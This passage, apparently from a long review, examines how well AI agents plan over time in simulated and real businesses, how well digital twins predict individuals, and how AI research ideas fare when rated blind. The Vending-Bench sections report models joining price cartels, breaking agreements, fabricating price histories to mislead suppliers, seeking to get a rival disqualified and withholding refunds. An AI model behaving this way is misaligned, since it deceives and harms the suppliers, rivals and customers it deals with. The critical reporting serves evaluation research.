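Andon calculates that a good strategy could earn $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000, which is about four times what Astra made. Epoch AI describes this as a strong human strategy and concludes that even the best models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. However, the $63,000 is an estimate by Andon, which built the simulation, not a human player's score. A person who had to discover the honest suppliers and the right prices might earn much less. The estimate shows that models have a lot of room to improve, but it doesn't show how they compare with people.

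The final balance also depends on more than planning. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 made less money than its predecessor and behaved better, though it still joined price cartels, less often. A model that won't invent a rival's offer may pay more for its stock, and the score doesn't distinguish that from poor planning. But dishonesty doesn't guarantee a good result. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to mislead suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5.

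### Competitors at the same location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines side by side and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July 2026, Andon had Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete. TechFeed gives their final balances as about $7,000, $7,400 and $3,200. (The $11,182 in the table is what Opus 5 averaged when it ran a machine alone.)

Inc. Russia describes how one price agreement failed. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus matched Sol's price. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

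Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin per bottle and gained a day's advantage. To do this, Sol had to predict how customers and rivals would respond, but only over a day or two. Other schemes required longer-term planning. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate his prices.

A plan that works in the Arena could be a bad plan for a real business. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across the July runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus also paid out only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. Management accepted complaints but never acted on them. A shopkeeper who behaved this way for a year might lose her customers or end up in court.

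Arena balances also depend on the other models competing. In September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 against two other new models, which ended with about $8,000 each. That result doesn't show how much better GPT-6 Sol is than July's winner, because the two faced different opponents.

### A start-up that has to take notes

He, Jain and colleagues thought that Vending-Bench gives feedback too quickly, since a bad price shows up in the next day's sales. In their *YC-Bench* (2026), a model instead runs a simulated start-up for a year, with $200,000 and eight employees. It earns money only by completing contracts on time. Each completed contract raises the pay of the employees who worked on it and builds trust with the client, which can eventually halve the work required for that client's later contracts.

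About a third of the clients are dishonest. When the model accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples, and the model pays a penalty if it misses the deadline. Nothing identifies these clients in advance. The model also sees only the last 20 turns of its history. To keep track of anything older, it has to write notes in a notepad that stays in view or choose to look up a client's record.

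Suppose a contract requires 1,200 units of work within 72 working hours, and the staff together complete 30 units an hour, so they finish in 40 hours. If a dishonest client triples the work to 3,600 units, they need 120 hours and miss the deadline. Even with honest clients, if the model accepts two 1,200-unit contracts at once and splits the staff between them, each takes 80 hours and both are late. If it accepts the second only after finishing the first, the total is still 80 hours, but both are on time because each deadline starts when the model accepts the contract.

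He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, while GPT-5.4 also ended above $1 million. Two other models made a profit on average. The remaining seven finished below their starting capital, and several went bankrupt at least once.

Dishonest clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies. Half of the models accepted contracts from these clients more often than if they had chosen at random, and in two-thirds of the runs the model never recorded a client to avoid. Opus 4.6 usually identified the dishonest clients by about turn 25, but in one run it accepted a contract in August from a client on its own blacklist.

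Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out the right rule but didn't follow it. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote down how to check whether the staff could meet a deadline and decided to take one contract at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four without inspecting them. It averaged about seven active contracts and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. He et al. see this as a gap between reasoning and execution, and it does look like one, but Sonnet was also following bad advice, because the instructions given to every model included "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible". Opus did well partly because it ignored that advice.

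He and colleagues call note-taking the strongest predictor of success. The three best models took a lot of notes, but Sonnet took more notes per turn than GLM-5 and still lost money. Gemini 3 Flash took hardly any and averaged $394,000. Notes seem to help only if the model records something useful and then acts on it. A stronger test would be to take the notepad away from a successful model and measure how much worse it does.

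Gemini 3.1 Pro's result may be the most interesting one for Finnveden's claim. The model slightly outdid a competition-winning planner on the problems that Corrêa and colleagues set, but in YC-Bench it took no notes and went bankrupt in two of three runs. Someone who had used the planning problems to choose a manager for the start-up would have chosen badly, although three runs are few and a different prompt might have helped.

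### What a simulated year leaves out

YC-Bench comes closer to testing long-term planning than any of the fixed questions do. The client a model chooses in January affects how much work a contract takes in June, and a model that grows too fast pays higher wages for the rest of the year. The effects of good and bad decisions both compound. A run took Opus 4.6 only about 70 minutes, so researchers could repeat the year under different starting conditions.

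But the model has only 15 commands, and none of them lets it argue with a client who has tripled the work. A real manager would phone the client, ask for more money or threaten to sue, and could also hire someone. In the simulation, the staff never change, every quantity is given as a number, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

The rules also stay fixed for the whole year. A model can lose money on one contract to find out whether a client cheats, because what it learns will still be true in December. In the real world, a competitor may open across the road, or an honest client may start cheating under a new boss. Some decisions are also too expensive to test by trial and error. The café couple can't sign five leases to see which street is best.

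Vending-Bench has more surprises, but its customers and suppliers are still simulated. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the test yields individual observations more than a firm basis for comparing models' reliability. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks the bad behaviour still matters. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that models do. The same uncertainty applies to good results, since a model might take risks in a game that it would avoid with a real company's money, or the reverse.

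### Shops with real customers

Andon has also put agents in charge of real shops. In Project Vend, which it ran with Anthropic, a version of Claude managed a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The companies told the agent to make a profit. It chose the products and prices and talked to customers on Slack, while Andon's staff did the physical work.

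Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let employees talk it into discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It announced that it would end the discounts but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. Newer models ran the business with better tools, including records of what the goods had cost, and a second agent acted as their manager. Losing weeks became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to a procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Employees could still talk the agents into bad ideas. Because the models and the tools changed together, the improvement doesn't show how much better the models had become at running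 a shop.

Anthropic reported both phases itself and had a commercial interest in the outcome, but it published plenty of embarrassing detail, which makes its account of the failures fairly credible. However, many of the customers worked on AI and enjoyed finding out what the agent would agree to, something ordinary shoppers might not do.

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the agents made all the business decisions, including what to stock and which suppliers to use. Andon's staff might help with ordering and restocking on request, for a fee. The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview with Andon's founders, describes such agents as operating without human oversight. That may be true of pricing, but staff who help with ordering could still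 notice a strange order before placing it.

Andon later took on larger projects, and its website now lists a shop, a café and a radio station. Distill Intelligence, which compiles company news, reports that an agent called Mona made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, closed business deals and lost money on one event to gain exposure. Accepting a loss now to gain customers later is the kind of choice that long-term planning involves. To judge whether it was a good choice, we would need to know whether the customers came, what the business cost to run and how often people at Andon stepped in.

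### Software and research under supervision

The most impressive field results come from programming. AI agents directed by one engineer ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. But people set the goal, and the engineer was there to correct the agents' course. The agents could also compare their work with the old version of Bun, which defined what the new one had to do. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and also sells programming agents, so it had an interest in the port's success.

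A port mostly tests execution, though keeping so many changes consistent also takes some planning. Whether Rust was the right choice is a separate question that depends on how many faults users find and how easily programmers can maintain the new code, which may take years to become clear.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, more than half of the successful agent tasks in its four-to-eight-hour category had needed human intervention. Its researchers also set the priorities. A task that succeeds with help is useful to the company, but it is weak evidence that the agent could have planned the work alone. One sentence from an experienced researcher, such as "that dataset is broken, use the other one", may supply the only judgement the agent was missing.

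### Errands based on real requests

Published success stories are a selected sample, because companies have more reason to announce a port that worked than one they abandoned. Records of what people ask their assistants to do avoid some of this selection. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started from more than 10 million requests that users had agreed to share. They grouped similar requests, had a language model describe typical situations, and paid developers to build 100 tasks around these. Each judge-graded task comes with a folder of emails, calendars, receipts and notes, some of them out of date. The requests are therefore realistic, but the people and files are invented.

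In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for four people. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that someone has booked the whole place for the evening. One guest can't eat shrimp paste, another can't eat sesame oil, and the host has to be back online by 8:45. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. In 331 attempts, it failed only because it didn't name every file it had used, which the host had asked it to do.

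The best of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. It passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks, compared with about 24% if each attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success. So Astra tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, much as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. Without the requirements about naming sources and rejecting outdated information, its score rose to 74.7%.

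Among the safety requirements the researchers list, the agent most often failed one about picking up a child from school, in 422 of 531 attempts (79.5%). The agent's plan had to keep the pick-up covered between 3:45 and 4:10, with a backup arranged in time, and the user was not to take a work call if the pick-up was unresolved.

UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that agents failed to take the pick-up into account in 79.5% of cases. That figure comes from a single task, although the article makes it sound like a general habit. An answer that never mentions the pick-up fails, but one that mentions it without arranging a backup might fail too. The grader was another language model, and when people checked 17 of its failing marks on safety requirements, they agreed with only 10. Even so, it is hard to dismiss so many failures, and a parent would be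 right not to trust an agent with the afternoon's schedule.

GPT-6.1 Sol graded the answers, but it also competed, coming third with 61.4%, and had helped to write the situations and screen the tasks. Such judges usually favour their own answers, so another judge might have ranked the top three differently, especially as only 1.1 percentage points separate them.

### How much belongs to the model

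Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, write that the harness is often what limits the length of task an agent can complete. They also list the relative contributions of model and harness as an open measurement problem. ShellBench is a good place to look at this because it ran nearly every model in five harnesses. Koc and colleagues broke down the average score of model *m* in harness *h* as

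y_mh = μ + a_m + b_h + e_mh

where μ is the overall average, a_m is how far the model is above or below it, b_h is the same for the harness, and e_mh is whatever is left. The overall average was 44.7%. Astra was 17.8 points above it, and the harness Claude Code was 1.8 points below it, so the first three terms predict 60.7% for Astra in Claude Code. It actually scored 55.4%. The remaining −5.3 points could mean that the two work badly together, or could partly be chance.

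Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, differences between models accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and differences between harnesses for 0.36%. These shares depend on which models are compared. The weakest model scored only 18.8%, which greatly increased the variation between models. Among the five best models, the model's share was 65.6% and the harness's was 16.5%. The right harness can also depend on the model. Astra scored 4.3 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and 7.6 points lower in another.

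The five harnesses in ShellBench also offer broadly similar help, while the setups in MacAgentBench, a test of 676 tasks on Apple computers, differ much more. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of the tasks in OpenClaw, a harness with ready-made recipes for common chores, but 39.2% when it could use only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. On tasks without a recipe, OpenClaw had no advantage, and most models did worse with it. A person had in effect planned the other tasks in advance, so the agent only had to follow the recipe.

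Memory is another part of the harness that can change a result. When He and colleagues let models in YC-Bench see their last 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini ended with more than twice as much money. But GPT-5.4 did best with 20. At 30, it stopped combining several steps into one turn and completed far less work. The two models do best with different settings, so neither setting shows the true planning ability of both.

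Whether an agent's success comes from the model or the harness hardly matters to a buyer, who will use the two together, but it matters a great deal for claims about what larger models will be able to do. If an agent runs a shop well because a procedure makes it check every price, a larger model might not need the procedure, or it might also fail to check prices without it. To find out, researchers would have to test both models with and without the procedure.

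### Where simulations and field results disagree

Agents in both real and simulated businesses have made sensible rules and then broken them. The agent running a real shop in Project Vend announced the end of its discounts and soon brought them back, and Sonnet 4.6 dropped its one-contract rule after a single turn in a simulation. The settings and the Claude models differed, so the inconsistency is less likely to be a quirk of one test.

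Their treatment of customers is harder to reconcile. The real shopkeeper gave away too much, while Opus 5 in the Arena withheld refunds it owed. Opus 5 is a much newer model, so training may explain the difference. The office's employees may also have been more persuasive than the simulated customers, or Opus 5 may have been tougher because it recognized that nobody would really lose money. The Arena result is therefore a poor guide to whether Opus 5 would be too generous or too harsh in a real shop.

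Human help also makes results from simulations hard to compare with results from real work. Nobody stepped in when Sonnet accepted four contracts in YC-Bench, and the company went bankrupt. In a real firm, someone might have noticed and cancelled three of them. A simulation may therefore understate how useful an agent would be under supervision. When a real project succeeds, human help may make the agent look more capable than it is alone. Running the same agent in a real shop and a simulated copy, and recording every human correction, would show how large these effects are.

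## Predictions about particular people, checked against what they said or did

Sam and her mislabelled bag were invented, so researchers use real volunteers to test a model's knowledge of a particular person. The language model usually acts as each volunteer's digital twin.

### Two hours of conversation

Researchers collect a lot of information about a volunteer, hold back some of the volunteer's answers, and have the model predict them. They also ask the volunteer the same questions again, often two weeks later. The rate at which people repeat their answers is called retest consistency, and it gives a rough idea of how well anyone could predict those answers.

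Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried this with 1,052 American adults. Each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked about their life story and views and followed up on their answers. They then filled in a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers have since updated the study, which now uses Claude Opus 5.5.

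On 150 survey questions, twins given the interview picked the same answer as the person they modeled 69.4% of the time. Twins also given the person's other survey answers reached 72.8%. The volunteers repeated 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later.

Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. The transcripts still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, and inferring this doesn't require knowing the student well. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the details that only a long conversation brings out seem to have added little to the twins' accuracy.

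### Dividing by retest consistency

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's retest consistency, so that the twin isn't penalised for failing to predict answers the person can't repeat. This raises 69.4% to about 87% and 72.8% to about 92%. An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns that this was a normalised score of this kind, not the share of answers the twins got right.

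The normalised score also makes ignorance look good. Someone who gave the most common answer to every question, for every person, would match 59.3% of the answers. Divided by 79.5%, that is about 75%, without any knowledge of any individual. A more useful calculation starts from this baseline:

(accuracy − baseline) / (retest consistency − baseline)

For the interview twins, this is (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 50%. For the twins with both kinds of data, it is about 67%, so personal data closed about two-thirds of the gap between knowing nothing about the individual and matching people's own consistency. This substantial gain is good evidence that the model can use what it reads about a person.

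Retest consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a twin's accuracy, though. Suppose Anna, the engineer who turned down a promotion, answers yes to some yes-or-no question 80% of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A twin that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, so its normalised score is 80/68, or 118%.

The twins were less accurate at predicting what people did with money. Park and colleagues put every choice in the economic games on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the prediction error. Twins given both survey data and a two-hour interview were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The interviews therefore did not help the model predict how people would treat another player. The volunteers' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The twins' choices were also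 closer than the volunteers' to those that would maximise a player's earnings.

### A small error with no knowledge of anyone

Suppose 100 colleagues rate the statement "I enjoy meeting new people" from 1 to 5. Five of them answer 1, twenty answer 2, fifty answer 3, twenty answer 4 and five answer 5. A twin that answers 3 for everybody is right for fifty people, one point off for forty and two points off for ten. Its average error is 0.6 points. Because the largest possible error is four points, many researchers would report this as an accuracy of 1 − 0.6/4, or 85%.

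That twin cannot tell the shyest person in the office from the most outgoing. Suppose a colleague knows everyone well but thinks they are all a little more sociable than they say. Her predictions are one point too high for everyone except the five people who answered 5, whom she gets right. Her average error is 0.95 points, so her accuracy is only 76%. But her predictions correlate with the real answers at 0.97, because she puts people in almost the right order. The twin's predictions don't vary, so their correlation is undefined, and researchers usually count it as zero.

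A test of whether a model can predict individuals therefore needs the correlation, across people, between its predictions and what they said or did, as well as the average error. It also helps to look separately at people far from the average, because a generic guess fails for them.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) made this second check in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging about 870 words per person, and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as the person who wrote the posts. For openness, which includes curiosity and imagination, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale. Random draws from the scores of a large population were off by 0.68 points on average, so GPT-4 seemed to have extracted some useful information from the posts.

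GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5 for openness, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will look accurate on average. Gemma, one of the small models, had an error of 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them.

In another test, the researchers gave the models each person's true scores on the five main personality traits and asked for matching answers. Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. These are old models, and a few hundred words of Facebook posts give a model much less information than a two-hour interview. The results are therefore little evidence of how well Opus 5.5 can predict the answers of Park's volunteers, but they show why average error alone is not enough to judge such predictions.

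### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough unfavourable evidence. The researchers used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions, and invited the same people back for 19 new studies. They registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a given article or apply for a given job. They then gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it answer the new questions as that person.

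The twins' accuracy, calculated as in the example above, was 74.8%. Random answers scored 62.9%, and GPT-4.1 scored 73.4% with no information about the person. With only fourteen demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, accuracy was 74.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from that of the full twins. For these outcomes, hundreds of additional answers barely improved accuracy.

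Across people, the twins' answers correlated with their humans' at 0.20 on average, slightly higher than the 0.15 or so for models given only demographic facts. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they were meant to represent.

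The twins did better on some questions than the average suggests. On a question about feeling a lack of control, personal data raised the correlation from about 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%. With that data, the twins were better at predicting who felt less in control than others, but their estimates of how much less were still off. Correlations tended to be higher for questions about personality, and lower for questions about politics and those where one answer sounds more respectable than the others.

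Digital twins can reproduce the result of a psychological experiment without any information about the participants. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 experiments from the original Twin-2K-500 data. One tests framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in terms of gains instead of losses. The two groups differed by 0.76 standard deviations among the people and 0.94 among their twins, which is a fairly good replication of the experiment.

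Wang and colleagues then tested whether the twins matched differences between people in the same group. If Anna took a bigger risk than Ben after seeing the same description, for example, Anna's twin should also take a bigger risk than Ben's. For framing, the correlation was 0.003. The twins reproduced how the description affected the average person but gave almost no information about who would differ from that average. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028, and only two were above 0.10. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

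### A more favourable result from household data

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results from a survey not designed for building twins. The German Socio-Economic Panel has interviewed people about their work, income, homes, families and health since 1984. For each of 500 participants in its 2023 round, the researchers gave three small open models basic demographic facts and up to 728 answers, then tested the models on 183 other questions.

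Their best accuracy was 78.8%, and their best correlation across people was 0.59, almost three times the average that Peng and colleagues found. They also measured one model's accuracy without any personal data. The table compares that model's gain from personal data with the gains in the two American studies. For Park's study, the figure without personal data comes from predicting the most common answer for everyone, while the other two come from a model that knew nothing about the person.

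| Questions | Without personal data | With personal data | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (Park's study) | 59.3% | 72.8% | 13.5 |
| German household panel | 65.4% | 76.2% | 10.8 |
| Nineteen new studies (Peng's study) | 73.4% | 74.8% | 1.4 |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the survey, while the other two studies gave partial credit for near misses. This is one reason the starting points differ so much.

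### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from how closely the test questions resemble the personal data the model already has. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew their test questions at random from the same survey round as that data. They removed near-duplicates, but answers about one household are still related, so a model that knows someone's job, working hours and rent has a good basis for guessing their income. Only 3.8% of the test questions were about attitudes, values and personality. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, where it is much less obvious which of 500 earlier answers matter. Knowing that someone is conscientious and dislikes risk is little help in predicting whether they would share a particular article.

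The type of correlation matters too. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's much higher correlations are calculated separately for each person, by comparing their answers with their twin's across questions. Suppose nearly everyone strongly agrees that they love their family and strongly disagrees that they enjoy filling in tax forms. A twin that gives these answers for everybody will have a high correlation with each person, even though its answers don't distinguish one person from another. Peng's 0.20 is a correlation across people on one question at a time, so giving everyone the same answer doesn't raise it.

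In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation on Twin-2K-500. Across questions, the correlations were medium to large. Across people, most were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were within the range random answers would produce. The same twins can therefore look good or poor depending on which correlation a researcher reports.

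Evidence that stronger models do better is mixed. Peng and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best average correlation was only 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) had twins predict whether people would buy products such as a 30-pack of fruit juice for $9.43. A small version of GPT-5.4 with the full survey history was right 57% of the time in one round and 56% in another, and larger models were not consistently better. The people themselves gave the same answer in both rounds 85% of the time.

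Deng and colleagues then replaced the long survey history with evidence from seven relevant questions, about spending restraint and a taste for unusual brands, and added rules for using it. This raised the small model's accuracy to 62% and 63%. The full history already contained those seven answers, so part of the original problem was that the model didn't use relevant information it already had. These results don't show how well Opus 5.5 could answer the questions in Peng's studies. Testing it on the same people and the same 164 outcomes would show how much of Park's success comes from the newer model and how much from easier questions.

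### How well friends, spouses and strangers do

People judge each other imperfectly too, so a correlation of 0.20 may be less poor than it sounds. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared human judgements with a computer model's, using 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The model predicted their scores from the pages they had liked on Facebook. Its predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgements. According to the University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers worked, only a spouse rivalled the model when it had enough Likes to analyse.

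Later work puts language models in roughly the same range as people. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* includes a comparison for 68 people whose Facebook friends rated them on a ten-item questionnaire. The friends' ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.30 on average, and the correlations for the models' inferences from social media were broadly similar. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, models rated symptoms of mental illness from short spoken diaries. Their ratings agreed with people's own reports at 0.42, compared with 0.43 to 0.45 for friends, family and clinicians in earlier research.

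Strangers can also judge some traits with some accuracy. *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?* cites research in which they did so from an essay, a photograph of the person's shoes or the state of the person's bedroom. So correctly judging that someone is outgoing doesn't require a close relationship. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* finds that models, like human outsiders, are best at judging the most visible traits.

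Human judges can also be accurate about a person's whole profile partly by describing a typical person. Psychologists distinguish this overall accuracy from distinctive accuracy, which concerns how that person differs from others. In *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities*, human judges did better than chance on both.

None of these human figures is directly comparable to the 0.20 from Peng's studies. A personality score combines many answers, so random errors partly cancel out, whereas many of Peng's outcomes are single reactions to something new. A spouse might also do badly at predicting whether someone would share a particular article. The twin studies described here compare the twins with generic models and with the volunteers themselves, but not with a friend or spouse predicting the same answers. Adding that comparison would be fairly inexpensive, and it would show whether 0.20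 is a poor result or close to what people can do.

### Persuasion without acquaintance

A system's ability to change someone's mind might suggest that it understands that person. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because they show what people did, whereas most digital-twin studies record only what people said they thought or would do.

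But persuasion doesn't require knowing the individual. A good charity advertisement raises money from thousands of people its writer has never met. An AI system may have more facts than a canvasser, answer objections faster, or stay polite for longer, any of which would help with almost anyone. It can also respond to what the person has just said. If Anna says that charities waste money on offices, the system can reply with the charity's running costs, but that reply would suit anyone who raised the same objection.

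An experiment could separate general persuasiveness from knowledge of the individual. A model would write one generic message and, for each volunteer, a message based on that volunteer's interview. Researchers would then randomly assign people to receive the generic message, their own message or one written for somebody else. Suppose 10% of people donate after the generic message, 13% after a message written for somebody else and 14% after their own. People's own messages then beat the generic one by four percentage points, but only one of those points comes from matching the message to the person. Perhaps the other three arise because the model writes livelier messages when it has an interview to work from.

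The remaining point could still come from demographic facts. A message written for Anna might work better on her than one written for a retired farmer because it mentions engineering. A test of knowledge about Anna herself should swap in a message written for another engineer of about her age. If her own message still works better, the model has probably used information that distinguishes her from similar people.

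Failure to persuade is equally hard to interpret. Anna's sister may know her well enough to see that no argument will change her mind about the promotion, while a stranger with a clever argument may keep trying. A test that measured only influence would score them the same, even though only her sister understands her.

### Years, change and motives

Friends and relatives learn about a person over years, from what the person does as well as what they say. A two-hour interview gives a model one person's summary of their life on one day. It can't show how they behave after a month of bad sleep, or whether they keep their promises. An assistant that works for someone for years could collect such evidence, but it could also have access to someone's records without knowing the person. ShellBench's agents could read a user's emails and calendar but still often failed to keep a school pick-up covered,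 and the user was invented, so the benchmark didn't test knowledge of a real person.

Whether AI systems can predict how a person will change is also largely untested. Most people change little in the two weeks between test and retest, which is why the second set of answers works as a benchmark. Over five years, however, someone may have a child, lose a job or leave a religion, and understanding a person includes some sense of how such events would affect them.

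Zhang and Ma tested twins on a survey that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic. They changed the date in the prompt, or the information about current events, and had the twins answer questions from one round of the survey. For three of the four models, accuracy varied by no more than half a percentage point. The models usually recognised the dates, but this hardly affected how well they predicted the answers. Some of the questions may have had little to do with the date, so the result is only weak evidence that twins fail to account for how people change.

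The German panel could provide a better test, since some of the same people have answered its questions repeatedly for decades. Kinzinger and Hartmann used only data from 2023. Another team could give a model someone's answers up to 2018, tell it what happened to that person afterwards, and have it predict their 2023 answers. The team should compare the model with a program that repeats the 2018 answers. If 80% of answers stay the same, that program is right 80% of the time without understanding anything, so the useful evidence is in the 20% that changed. The model would have to predict which answers changed and how, without wrongly predicting changes in the others.

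Motives that people don't report are the hardest to test, because most of these studies score predictions against the person's own account. Suppose Anna tells everyone, including the interviewer, that she turned down a promotion to spend more time with her children. A twin that repeats this is marked right, but one that infers from other things she said that she is afraid of failing as a manager again is marked wrong, even though her sister would agree with it. Peng's twins also predicted people's answers less well on questions where one answer is more respectable, which is where people have most reason to hide something.

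Records of behaviour partly avoid this problem. Youyou and colleagues examined life outcomes including drug use and physical health, and found that judgements based on Facebook Likes predicted some outcomes better than people's own personality ratings did. Behaviour can therefore contain information that self-descriptions leave out. But predicting what someone will do does not identify their motive. A model could correctly predict that Anna will refuse the next promotion too, whether she refuses because of her children, her fear of failing or both. Researchers could vary the offer, for example by proposing a higher position with no staff to manage. If Anna would accept that job, her sister's explanation looks better than Anna's own.

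## Research ideas rated blind and then carried out

Nobody can check a new research idea the way Anna can check a prediction about herself, so evaluators have asked experts to rate such ideas and then paid other researchers to carry them out.

### Proposals from people and from a model

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of this kind. They recruited 49 researchers who work on language models, mostly PhD students, and paid each $300 to write one proposal within ten days. The five best would earn another $1,000. Participants chose from seven topics, such as making models' answers more factual or less biased. Every proposal had to concern prompting, the way people word and arrange a model's instructions, because such projects need little computing power.

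For each human proposal, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic. The agent searched for related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, and new ones became rarer as the agent went on, so generating more would mostly have produced repeats. The first author also picked a second set of 49 proposals from the agent's output by hand, to see how much the agent's ranking limited the quality of its proposals.

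To keep reviewers from recognising the machine's proposals by their style, all proposals followed the same template, from a problem statement to a fallback plan, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the machine's were right half the time, the same as guessing. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews with scores from 1 to 10. Some of them had also written proposals, but none saw their own.

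Reviewers gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty, the hand-picked AI proposals 5.81, and the human proposals 4.84. The difference between the AI and human proposals was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review once, counted each idea once, or compared the scores each reviewer gave to the two groups. Reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible and slightly better overall, but both differences could easily be chance.

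These scores are opinions, and the reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the same ideas near the top and bottom. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers about language models at ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, agreed 71.9% of the time.

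The agent was also competing with fairly typical human ideas rather than people's best work. Of the 49 participants, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the participants placed theirs in about the top 43% of the ideas they had ever worked on. They spent about five and a half hours writing up their proposals.

### A hundred hours per idea

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each to find out whether the ideas worked. The researchers named topics they knew, and the organisers randomly gave each of them a human or an AI idea without saying which it was. Twenty-four got AI ideas and 19 got human ones. All 43 had three months, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method, and they handed in their code and a four-page paper. Fifty-eight reviewers,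 who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

The table gives the average scores of these 43 ideas before and after execution.

| Score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
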